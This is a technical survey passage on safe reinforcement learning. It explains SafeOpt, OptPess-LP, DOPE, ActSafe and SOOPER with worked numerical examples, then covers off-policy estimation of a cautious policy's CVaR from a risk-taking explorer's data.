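SafeOpt next tries the most uncertain setting in either of two overlapping groups of safe settings. One group contains the settings that might be the best, judged by their upper bounds. The other contains the "expanders", which would make a new setting safe if their true value were as high as their upper bound. Setting 5 is an expander if its upper bound is 7, because a value that high would make everything up to setting 10 safe. If trials there narrow the bounds on its comfort to 5 and 5.6, settings up to 8 become safe, because comfort at setting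 8 is at least 5 − 3 = 2.

If comfort at setting 8 then turns out to be between 2.3 and 2.7, SafeOpt stops expanding in that direction. To establish that setting 9 is safe, it would need a lower bound of 3 at setting 8, and the values at the other safe settings are too low to establish this either. SafeOpt will therefore never try setting 12, even though it may be the best setting.

The theorem in the SafeOpt paper allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried is safe, and after a finite number of trials SafeOpt can identify a setting whose value is within ε of the best one *reachable* from the starting set. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same information and precision could certify anything beyond the reachable region. The learner has still stagnated by the definition used here, but it could get further only with more prior knowledge or by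 accepting some risk.

### Small tables of states: OptPess-LP and DOPE

In reinforcement learning, the learner has to judge whole policies without knowing how its actions change the state. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem for environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The expected total cost of each episode's policy must be at most $\tau$. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a safe policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c_0$ is known and strictly below $\tau$.

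Before each episode, OptPess-LP adjusts its estimates of the reward and cost of every action in every state:

$$\bar r=\hat r+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}},\qquad \bar c=\hat c+(1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}.$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ are the averages observed so far, $N$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step of the episode, and $Z$ is a logarithmic factor. Rarely tried actions therefore have adjusted rewards and costs above their observed averages. The algorithm then uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is within the limit. At first even the safe policy looks too costly, so the agent follows that policy until the policy's adjusted cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $\tau$.

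The reward multiplier $\alpha$ must be larger than the cost multiplier because the extra cost can rule out the truly best policy. A mixture that follows the best policy in some episodes and the safe one in the rest still satisfies the safety constraint with the extra cost included. With a large enough bonus, the optimistic value of this mixture is at least the true value of the best policy, so the agent still has an incentive to explore.

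Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no episode's policy breaks the limit. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2022), in *DOPE*, prove the same for an algorithm with a second kind of optimism. DOPE also plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, and its extra cost is large enough to cover the error this can cause. With $\Delta=\tau-c_0$ as the gap between the limit and the safe policy's cost, the leading terms of the regret after $K$ episodes are, up to logarithmic factors,

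$$\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3AK}\;\;\text{for OptPess-LP}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\,S\sqrt{AK}\;\;\text{for DOPE}.$$

Both bounds grow with the square root of $K$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. DOPE's bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes a later version, DOPE+, that removes another factor of about $\sqrt H$ and still has no violations.

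Liu and colleagues also cover the case in which the learner does not know a safe policy, only that one exists and what its cost is. Their second algorithm then keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. But episodes below the limit offset episodes above it in this total, so the constant does not bound the harm done in the episodes that exceed the limit.

### How long pessimism delays learning

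Liu and colleagues reported no experiments, so Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP themselves. One test had three states, two actions and six steps per episode, with a cost limit of 3 and a safe policy with a cost of 0.6. OptPess-LP stayed on the safe policy for long stretches, much as it did in the StepMix experiments described earlier, while DOPE moved to better policies much sooner. Neither violated the constraint, but an algorithm that was optimistic without being pessimistic violated it heavily. The difference between OptPess-LP and DOPE was larger in a media-streaming task, where OptPess-LP had still not explored enough by the time DOPE's regret had begun to level off.

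The formulas explain the delay. In the three-state test, with 200,000 episodes and a 1% chance of failure, OptPess-LP needs about 8,800 visits to an action in a given state and step before the extra cost falls to 1. No step can cost more than 1, so until then the cost estimate is almost uninformative. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theoretical limit on episodes spent on the safe policy is about 29,000 for OptPess-LP and 4,000 for DOPE.

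The safe policy also needs some slack below the cost limit. If its cost were 2.9 instead of 0.6, DOPE's regret bound would be 24 times as large and its bound on the length of the initial phase 576 times as large. In the experiments, however, safe policies with costs closer to the limit led to somewhat lower regret, presumably because they earned more reward while the agent was still following them. The bounds describe the worst case and are a poor guide to choosing the initial safe policy.

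### ActSafe: information first, reward later

Tables do not work for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, use a learned model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with its epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n$ about that prediction after $n$ episodes. The models that fit the data form a set $\mathcal M_n$. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the limit $d$ even under the worst of them:

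$$\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le d.$$

ActSafe works in two stages. In the expansion stage, it ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy is expected to visit the most uncertain states and actions. The new data shrink the set of plausible models, which lowers the worst-case cost of other policies, so more of them qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward among the policies that qualify as safe by then.

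The expansion stage is necessary because the best policy may be outside the initial safe set, and data that would bring it inside may come from low-reward places that an agent following the reward has no reason to visit.

Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe satisfies the constraint in every episode and finds a policy within ε of the best one in the reachable set. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise and at least one policy known to be safe. The guarantee also requires a lot of data, because the number of episodes needed grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

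In the experiments closest to the theory, the model was a Gaussian process and the tasks were to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the model's average prediction, without pessimism, incurred costs, and so did an earlier exploration algorithm with no safety mechanism. Both reached a higher final reward than ActSafe.

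The larger tasks used camera images and neural networks. A network with random initial weights cannot ensure safety without prior knowledge, according to As and colleagues, so every algorithm first collected 200,000 steps of data without having to respect the safety constraint. These steps were less than 5% of all the data, but any violations in them happened during training and should be counted. After this warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than three other algorithms in navigation tasks over ten seeds. Its reward was slightly lower than that of LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm that also uses a learned model.

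The clearest evidence against stagnation comes from versions of these tasks that rewarded the agent only when it succeeded. An agent that explored only for reward did much worse than ActSafe in all three. ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

### SOOPER: checking the budget at every step

The robot may perform its task arbitrarily badly until ActSafe's separate expansion stage ends. Wendl and colleagues combine the stages in SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). SOOPER starts with a conservative prior policy $\hat\pi$ trained in a simulator or on recorded data. An exploration policy $\pi_n$ acts in the real environment, and the prior policy takes over when the cost budget is at risk.

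To decide when that is, SOOPER estimates what an episode will cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the prior policy acts from then on. Finding the worst plausible model for this calculation is too hard. SOOPER therefore simulates with the model's average prediction $\mu_n$ and adds a charge for uncertainty at each step:

$$Q_{c,n}^{\hat\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_{\text{pess}}\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

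During an episode it also keeps a running total $c_{<t}$ of the discounted cost so far. The exploration policy may act at step $t$ only if

$$\Phi=c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_{c,n}^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. At $t=2$, where $\gamma^t$ is 0.81, the exploration policy proposes a fast line past an obstacle. The model predicts a cost of 5 for taking this action and then following the prior policy.

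| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Charge for uncertainty | Φ | Policy that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 + 0.81 × 8 = 10.48 | Prior |
| After more data | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 4 + 0.81 × 6.5 = 9.27 | Exploration |
| Early, with no cost so far | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 + 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 | Exploration |

More data make the action acceptable even though the prediction hasn't changed. The last row shows that the running total also matters. If an episode has gone well so far, more of the budget is left for exploration, so the agent can reach states that the prior policy would avoid.

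### Training episodes that end at the fallback

Between real episodes, SOOPER trains the exploration policy inside the learned model, where collisions do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as an action would trigger the fallback. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that state on.

With this final reward, the agent learns when to avoid the fallback. Suppose the prior policy would earn 6 from a certain corner. The agent learns to take a route that stays within the budget if that route would earn 8, but to let the prior policy take over if the best such route would earn only 5. Unlike SAILR's fixed penalty for an intervention, the final reward matches what should happen on the real robot. It also replaces the cost constraint during training, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent.

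When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs remained high in the two tasks they tested, because the exploration policy received no signal that it was triggering the fallback. With the endings in place, the agent used the prior policy less as training went on.

The full objective adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\pi_n\in\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+\big(\gamma^t\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\sqrt{\gamma^t}\,\lambda_{\text{expand}}\big)\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big],$$

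where $\tilde r$ is the reward, including the final reward at a fallback. The exploration bonus makes up for errors in the predicted reward. The expansion bonus pays for data that will make the safety check less strict later. Both reward the agent for visiting uncertain states, but the expansion bonus discounts the future less. With $\gamma=0.99$, uncertainty at step 200 has a weight of 0.13 in the exploration bonus and 0.37 in the expansion bonus.

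The same uncertainty adds a bonus to this objective and raises the cost used in the safety check. The agent therefore seeks out unfamiliar states, but the safety check stops it when the prior policy might no longer be able to finish the episode within budget. Data collected just inside this boundary then expand the region the agent can explore.

The bonuses need tuning. On the cart-pole swing-up task, regret was lowest at an intermediate level of optimism. The agent did not expand its safe region enough with less optimism, and it spent too much time exploring with more.

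### SOOPER's two theorems

Wendl and colleagues prove both of their theorems under these assumptions:

- The noise in the dynamics is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- Dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
- The dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions, and a known number limits how complicated they are.
- The prior policy satisfies the constraint under every initially plausible model, and its expected future cost from any state is no higher than the best policy's.
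- The model is calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the true dynamics stay within its stated uncertainty at every point and in every episode.

By the safety theorem, SOOPER then satisfies the expected-cost constraint in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem requires an impractically large $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$. With a discount of 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2 and costs of at most 1 per step, the required value is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.01 in a single prediction then adds 59 to the cost estimate, although no episode can cost more than 100 in total. The practical version uses a smaller multiplier chosen by the user. In an ablation, larger multipliers kept costs within the limit more reliably but earned less reward.

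The regret theorem compares the total reward over $N$ episodes with that of the best safe policy:

$$R(N)\le\mathcal O\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N\big).$$

$\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain, the most information the data could provide about the dynamics. The proof splits the loss into planning errors and interruptions by the prior policy, and shows that both shrink with the model's uncertainty. Average loss per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. This condition holds for very smooth dynamics but not for every function class in common use. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, this one limits how badly the agent can perform while still learning.

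### Luck and the running total

The safety proof has a gap when the dynamics are random. It treats the prior policy's *expected* future cost before a step as an upper bound on its future cost from the next state, but the step can lead to a state where that cost is higher.

Suppose the budget is 10, the model is perfect, and there is no discounting. An exploratory action incurs no cost itself, but leads with equal probability to a good state, where the prior policy would incur a cost of 2, or a bad one, where it would incur 16. The expected cost is 9, which is within the budget, so SOOPER allows the action. In the bad state, the prior policy takes over and incurs 16. In the good state, most of the budget is left, so SOOPER allows another exploratory action that raises the expected cost to 9. The average over both cases is 12.5, which exceeds the budget even though each action passed the check.

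The rule lets the agent use the budget left over when random outcomes are favorable, but it cannot recover budget lost to unfavorable ones. Deducting the expected cost that each exploratory action adds to the prior policy's, as in SAILR's advantage, would fix this. The tabular algorithms and ActSafe avoid the problem because they check a complete policy before the episode begins. The gap would not arise without randomness, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because its formula for $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ divides by the noise level.

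### Simulated tasks and the comparison with SAILR

In Wendl and colleagues' experiments, SOOPER's measured costs stayed within the limit throughout training in all five simulated tasks. The tasks included a walking humanoid and a race car, and each was run with five seeds. The prior policies came from simulators with slightly different physics, such as a changed pole length or tyre model. The researchers compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard algorithms for constrained problems, all starting from the same prior policies. SOOPER matched or outperformed every other algorithm that also stayed within the limit.

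A separate experiment shows why the choice of fallback policy matters. A robot had to reach goals half the size of those its prior policy was trained on. SOOPER used that policy both as the fallback and as the starting point for exploration. A version of SAILR with the same starting policy and a hand-written fallback that only braked satisfied the constraint but learned more slowly. Two other versions trained their exploration policies from scratch, and neither converged within 200 episodes, even with SOOPER's fallback. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore comes from starting with a policy that can already do most of the task.

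SOOPER was also fairly robust to the quality of its prior. On a harder navigation task, it reached near-optimal performance from three prior policies that differed in caution. It stayed within the limit when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions ranging from −1 to 1, although this noise did not fit the theory's assumptions and the prior policies had trained without it.

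### The race car

The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions per second and delays in both steering and position measurements. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a physics-based simulator, and SOOPER then continued learning on the car itself. Over five seeds, training roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the cost stayed within the limit throughout.

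So the system passed both tests set out at the start, with no constraint violations during training and a clear improvement over the baseline. But the constraint still allowed some collisions, because the cost of touching a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy and a gentle touch used up little of the budget.

Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment without relying directly on the simulator. They recorded 25,000 steps on the real car, roughly ten minutes of driving, and trained a cautious prior policy on that data. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy and stayed within the limit. However, the simulator-trained policy controlled the car during those recordings, so even this version needed an acceptable policy to start.

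### Where the uncertainty estimates come from

All of these guarantees fail if the model is overconfident, and calibration is hard to verify. SafeOpt has been used in practice the longest of these methods, but its users mostly do not meet its conditions. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists implementations that replace the proven confidence interval with a fixed two, three or four standard deviations, which voids the guarantee.

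The original formula gives intervals too wide to be practical. For a function of complexity 1, an information gain of 5, 100 trials and a 1% chance of failure, the interval extends about 1,080 standard deviations on each side. A newer formula in the same paper reduces this to 5.6 if the noise level is 1, which is usable.

But both formulas need an upper limit on the function's complexity, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive this limit from what they know about a machine. If they set it too low, SafeOpt violates its constraint, as experiments confirmed. If they set it very high as a precaution, the intervals widen and the safe region hardly grows. The proofs for SOOPER and ActSafe also assume such a limit.

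One remedy, Fiedler and colleagues' LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose informative trials. It decides what is safe from the measurements, a limit on the noise and the Lipschitz constant. If noise in the comfort example is at most 0.5, a single reading of 4.5 at setting 3 means that comfort there is at least 4, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. A poorly tuned model can therefore slow learning but cannot make it unsafe. Engineers must still supply the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant, but they can often get these from physics or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the complexity limit but estimates it from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability.

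On large tasks, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found this estimate reliable in practice, but no theorem guarantees that networks trained on the same data will disagree wherever they are wrong.

### Smoothness, resets and rare disasters

Smoothness lets the agent draw conclusions about places it has not visited, but contact breaks it. A car's motion changes abruptly when it crosses the last millimetre and touches a tyre. The costs in SOOPER's navigation experiments also jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so they do not satisfy the Lipschitz assumption. The good results in those experiments are evidence that the method tolerates some jumps, but the theorems do not cover them.

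The theory also assumes that each episode ends with a reset to a new starting state. On the race track, a person can do this by putting the car back. Wendl and colleagues say that learning from a single continuous run, without resets, is an open problem, as is handling constraints that must hold in particular states.

The safe starting policy is the hardest requirement to drop. Every algorithm in this section that guarantees no violations has one, and its quality determines how far the safe region can grow. If the agent can reach a better policy only through policies that it cannot use the model to certify as safe, it stays where it is, as SafeOpt does at setting 8.

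SOOPER limits expected cost, so it can accept an action that is usually harmless and occasionally disastrous. The simulation experiments might not reveal this, because Wendl and colleagues averaged cost over 128 trajectories, and one trajectory with a cost of 1,000 raises that average by less than 8. A limit on CVaR would count such a trajectory much more heavily, but SOOPER's cost estimate is only a predicted mean plus a penalty for epistemic uncertainty. More data reduce that penalty, even when an action's rare disasters are due purely to chance.

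## Estimating a cautious policy's worst outcomes from a risk-taking explorer's data

To enforce a limit on CVaR, engineers need to know how the cautious target policy behaves in its worst cases. In a split system, that policy may never have acted, and the data come from an explorer that takes more risks. The data may contain many accidents that the cautious policy would avoid and few of those it would still have. Estimating one policy's performance from another's data is called off-policy evaluation, and it is harder for the worst outcomes than for the average.

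### Reweighting trajectories

The standard method is importance sampling, the reweighting of recorded episodes described earlier. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Its probability is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities differ between the target policy $\pi$ and the explorer $\beta$, so everything else cancels in a trajectory's weight, which is the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies:

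$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\beta(\tau)}=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

For any quantity $f$ that depends on the trajectory, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_\pi[f]=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)f(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\beta(\tau)\,\rho(\tau)f(\tau)=\mathbb E_\beta[\rho f].$$

Averaging $\rho f$ over the explorer's trajectories therefore estimates the average of $f$ under the target policy, without a model of the environment. The explorer must record its action probabilities and have some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take.

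Suppose every state offers a safe action and a risky one. The explorer picks each half the time, and the target policy picks the safe one 99% of the time. A safe step multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and a risky step multiplies it by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. With ten steps per episode, 10,000 trajectories look like this:

| Risky actions in the trajectory | Expected number | Weight of each | Share of the target policy's own trajectories |
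|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 926 | 90.4% |
| 1 | 98 | 9.4 | 9.1% |
| 2 or more | 9,893 | below 0.1 | 0.4% |

About ten trajectories have to represent 90% of what the target policy would do. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) describes measuring the loss of precision by the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of the target policy's own trajectories that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation divides the number of trajectories by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is 0.5 × 1.98² + 0.5 × 0.02² = 1.9604 per step, or about 838 over ten steps. The 10,000 trajectories are therefore equivalent to about 12 from the target policy, which leaves the equivalent of 0.6 of a trajectory for estimating the worst 5% of outcomes.

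If an episode with only safe actions still fails by chance 5% of the time, the dataset has a 61% probability of containing no such failure. The target policy would produce about 450 of these failures in 10,000 episodes.

The figure of 12 is only a guide. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) repeats a caution from the statistician Art Owen that the usual formula leaves out the distribution of the rewards, which also affects the precision of an estimate.

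Longer episodes make the problem much worse. With 20 steps, the explorer would need 8.4 million trajectories to match 12 of the target policy's. An explorer that acts more like the target policy would need far fewer. If it picked the safe action 90% of the time, 10,000 of its ten-step trajectories would match about 4,200 of the target policy's.

### From weights to CVaR

Reweighting the returns themselves estimates only their average. To get CVaR, one first estimates the whole distribution by setting $f$ to 1 if the return is at most $x$ and to 0 otherwise:

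$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_i\,\mathbb 1[G_i\le x].$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of trajectory $i$, and $\hat F(x)$ estimates the probability that the target policy's return is at most $x$.

If the explorer chose the safe and risky actions 50 times each in 100 one-step episodes, and the target policy would choose the safe action 90% of the time, each safe episode has a weight of 1.8 and each risky one a weight of 0.2.

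| Action | Return | Records | Estimated probability under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | −50 | 20 | 4% |
| Safe | −20 | 2 | 3.6% |
| Safe | 5 | 48 | 86.4% |
| Risky | 30 | 30 | 6% |

The explorer's CVaR at level 10% is −50. For the target policy, the worst 10% consists of 4% at −50, 3.6% at −20 and 2.4% at 5, which gives (−2 − 0.72 + 0.12)/0.1 = −26. This estimate depends heavily on the two safe records that ended at −20. If a third safe record had ended at −20 instead of 5, CVaR would be −30.5. Changing one more risky record from 30 to −50 would lower it only to −27.1.

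Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, analyse this estimator for one-step problems such as choosing a treatment for each patient. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated distribution function (capped at 1) is nowhere wrong by more than

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4w_{\max}\log(4/\delta)}{n}+2\sqrt{\frac{2w_2\log(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

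where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight and $w_2$ the average squared weight. If rewards lie between 0 and $D$, the resulting error in CVaR at level α is at most $D\varepsilon/\alpha$. The division by α allows for the possibility that the whole error falls in the tail.

With the 50% explorer, the 99% target policy, a single step and 10,000 records, $\varepsilon$ is 0.086 at 95% confidence. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the average is then at most 0.086, but the bound on the error in CVaR at level 5% is 1.7, which is larger than the whole range of rewards. Reducing the CVaR bound to 0.1 would take about 2.8 million records.

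Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound, especially with a good model of the rewards. Huang and colleagues' doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predicted distribution and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. On one dataset, it needed about a tenth as much data as plain reweighting to reach the same accuracy. On another, where the model was poor at first, the estimator did worse than reweighting until it had more data.

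*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reweighting to problems with many steps and adds confidence bounds. The method computes a confidence interval for the distribution function at several chosen returns, then joins the intervals into a band, which is possible because a distribution function never decreases. The lower bound on CVaR is the CVaR of the worst distribution that fits in the band. This distribution puts as much probability as the band allows on the lowest possible return, which the user must supply.

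Suppose the band allows up to 3% of outcomes to fall below the lowest chosen return. If the lowest possible return is −100, those outcomes alone contribute 0.03 × (−100)/0.05 = −60 to the bound on CVaR at level 5%. If the lowest possible return is −1,000, they contribute −600 with the same data.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation system and a navigation task. The estimates were accurate, but the bounds on CVaR needed more data to tighten than the bounds on the median. Bounds computed by repeatedly resampling the data were much tighter, but they are approximate and can miss the true value more often than intended.

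The method's variance still grows exponentially with the length of the episode. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned model of the environment to reduce the variance in problems with many steps. It also proves a lower limit on the error of any method, which matches its own method's error bound up to a constant, so no estimator can remove the difficulty in the worst case without further assumptions.

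### Fitting the distribution one step at a time

One such assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. An estimator can then combine pieces of different trajectories instead of searching for whole trajectories that look like the target policy's. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, do this with an algorithm called Fitted Likelihood Estimation, which works backwards from the last step:

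1. Fit a model of the reward distribution at the last step for each state and action.
2. Go back one step. For each recorded transition, draw the next action from the target policy and a future return from the model just fitted.
3. Add the recorded reward to that future return, and fit a new model to the sums.
4. Repeat until the first step, where the model describes the return of the whole episode.

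The explorer's action probabilities don't appear, and no weights multiply along the trajectory. For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the error in CVaR is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{4\sqrt C\,H^{2.5}}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded steps and $L$ is a logarithmic factor that grows with the number of candidate models.

The constant $C$ measures data coverage. It is at most the largest ratio between how often the target policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If the target policy visits a pair that the explorer never visits, this ratio is infinite, and the bound is useless unless the models can generalise from other pairs.

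One factor of the horizon $H$ in the bound comes from the range of possible returns, another from errors that add up over $H$ steps, and the remaining $\sqrt H$ from dividing the data among the steps. The factor $1/\alpha$ arises, as in the one-step bound, because a small error in the distribution may lie entirely in the tail. To keep the bound fixed, the amount of data must grow in proportion to $C H^5/\alpha^2$, so doubling the episode length takes 32 times as much data, and going from the worst 50% of outcomes to the worst 5% takes 100 times as much.

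How much this helps in the ten-step example depends on the environment. If both actions lead back to the same few states, the explorer visits those states as often as the target policy does, and $C$ is about 2. If the last state is reachable only through an unbroken run of safe actions, $C$ is over 900, and the earlier problem remains. Even with $C$ = 2, the bound is too loose to certify a policy. With 1,000 candidate models per step, it requires about 16 billion recorded steps to guarantee an error below 1 in the CVaR at level 5%, on a scale from 0 to 10.

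The proof also requires the candidate models at each step to include the true distribution of the sums in step 3. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 20-step task in which one wrong action leads to a bad state for the rest of the episode. With a suitable type of model, the estimated distribution misplaced about 4% of the probability. That error is small enough for most purposes, but if all of the misplaced probability belonged in the worst 5% of outcomes, most of that tail would be wrong. The data were also unusually good, because the researchers sampled the good and bad states equally at every step. A real explorer would reach the good state late in the episode only if it had made no mistakes.

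### Keeping the new policy near the data

A learner can also avoid large weights by changing its policy only a little at a time. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, present an algorithm, off-policy TRC, that maximises reward under a limit on the CVaR of cost. To estimate the average cost $J_C$ of a proposed policy $\pi'$, it starts from the measured cost of the current policy $\pi$ and adds a correction from older data:

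$$J_C(\pi')\approx J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s,a\sim\beta}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}A_C^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

$\beta$ stands for the earlier policies that collected the data, and $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The formula uses one ratio per step instead of a product over the episode, which keeps the weights moderate, but the estimate is biased because it uses the states the earlier policies visited. Kim and Oh prove that this error is small if the proposed policy is close to both the current policy and the old data.

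The algorithm estimates the average squared cost in the same way, then computes CVaR from the mean and spread using WCSAC's formula, which assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. For a policy that costs 500 in one episode in 100 and nothing otherwise, the formula gives a CVaR of 138 at level 1%, but the true value is 500. At level 12.5%, which Kim and Oh used in their experiments, it gives 87 instead of 40.

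The trust region, which limits the size of each update, shrinks as the current policy moves away from the data. If the KL divergence between the old policies and the current one is $K$, the divergence allowed for the next update is

$$\delta+\frac K2-\sqrt{K\left(\delta+\frac K4\right)}.$$

With Kim and Oh's setting of δ = 0.001, the learner can use all of δ when $K$ is zero, 38% of it when $K$ is 0.001, and 8% when $K$ is 0.01. This works when the data come from slightly older versions of the same policy, as they did in the experiments. If a very different explorer collected the data, the cautious policy could hardly change.

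Kim and Oh tested the algorithm on two simulated walking robots, three Safety Gym tasks and a wheeled robot called Jackal. In every task, either the algorithm or its risk-neutral version had the best score and the fewest total violations in training. The score divides reward by one plus the number of violations, so it has the same weaknesses as Recovery RL's ratio. A variant that treated the old data as if the current policy had collected them had more violations. In the Jackal simulation, agents trained with WCSAC and another CVaR method stayed at the starting point.

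The Jackal policy trained at level 12.5% then ran for ten real-world episodes without further training and had no violations. This is weak evidence about its worst outcomes, because a policy that fails in a quarter of its episodes would still complete ten without a failure about 6% of the time. During training on one navigation task, violations totaled about 45,000 with the standard settings and about 28,000 when each update used twice as much data.

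### Which risks give useful data

Evaluating a policy requires much less data coverage than finding the best one. The data need to cover only the situations and actions that the evaluated policy would produce (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study how to choose the data-collecting policy for this purpose. They find that favouring high-reward actions reduces the variance of the estimate but may leave out actions that the evaluated policy would take.

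Whether a risk-seeking explorer helps depends on where it takes its risks. Suppose a delivery robot can take a cleared path or an icy one. The target policy takes the icy path in 1% of deliveries, walks slowly there, and falls 10% of the time. In 10,000 deliveries of its own, it would fall on the ice only about ten times, so an estimate of its fall rate would have a typical relative error of about 32%.

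An explorer that takes the icy path in 20% of deliveries, and also walks slowly there, falls about 200 times. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and the typical error drops to about 7%. The explorer's data are better for this purpose than the target policy's because the explorer more often visits dangerous conditions that the target policy will also meet. CeSoR's sampler, described earlier, uses the same effect.

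Suppose the explorer also takes risks on the ice and runs 95% of the time. It walks slowly in only 100 of its 2,000 icy deliveries and falls in about ten of those, so the data are no better than the target policy's own. The other 1,900 deliveries may include hundreds of falls, but those falls are almost no help in predicting what happens to a robot that walks slowly. If the explorer always runs on the ice, it provides no direct evidence about slow walking.

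An explorer that gathers data on the tail should therefore take risks to reach dangerous conditions and then often act as the target policy would. An optimistic explorer such as ORAC's isn't designed to do this, because it is optimized to find reward rather than information about the target policy's failures. Outside a simulator, the 190 additional falls on the ice would also be real.

### Spending a test budget on the tail

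In a simulator, engineers can start on the ice instead of waiting for an explorer to reach it. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a fixed number of simulator queries. For each query, the evaluator picks a state and an action, then observes the reward and the next state. The evaluator uses the results to build a model of the environment and compute the policy's CVaR.

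Let $\sigma_g$ measure how much the CVaR estimate varies with the random result of a query at state-action pair $g$. If that pair gets a share $w_g$ of $N$ queries, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac1N\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g},$$

and it is smallest when the shares are proportional to $\sigma_g$. For two pairs with values of 1 and 3, an equal split gives 20/N, while a split of 25% to 75% gives 16/N. The gain can be much larger. Bourigault and colleagues construct a case with ten pairs that the policy visits equally often and whose rewards have the same mean and variance. Only one of them can produce a return below the CVaR cutoff, and the best allocation has a tenth of the error of equal sampling.

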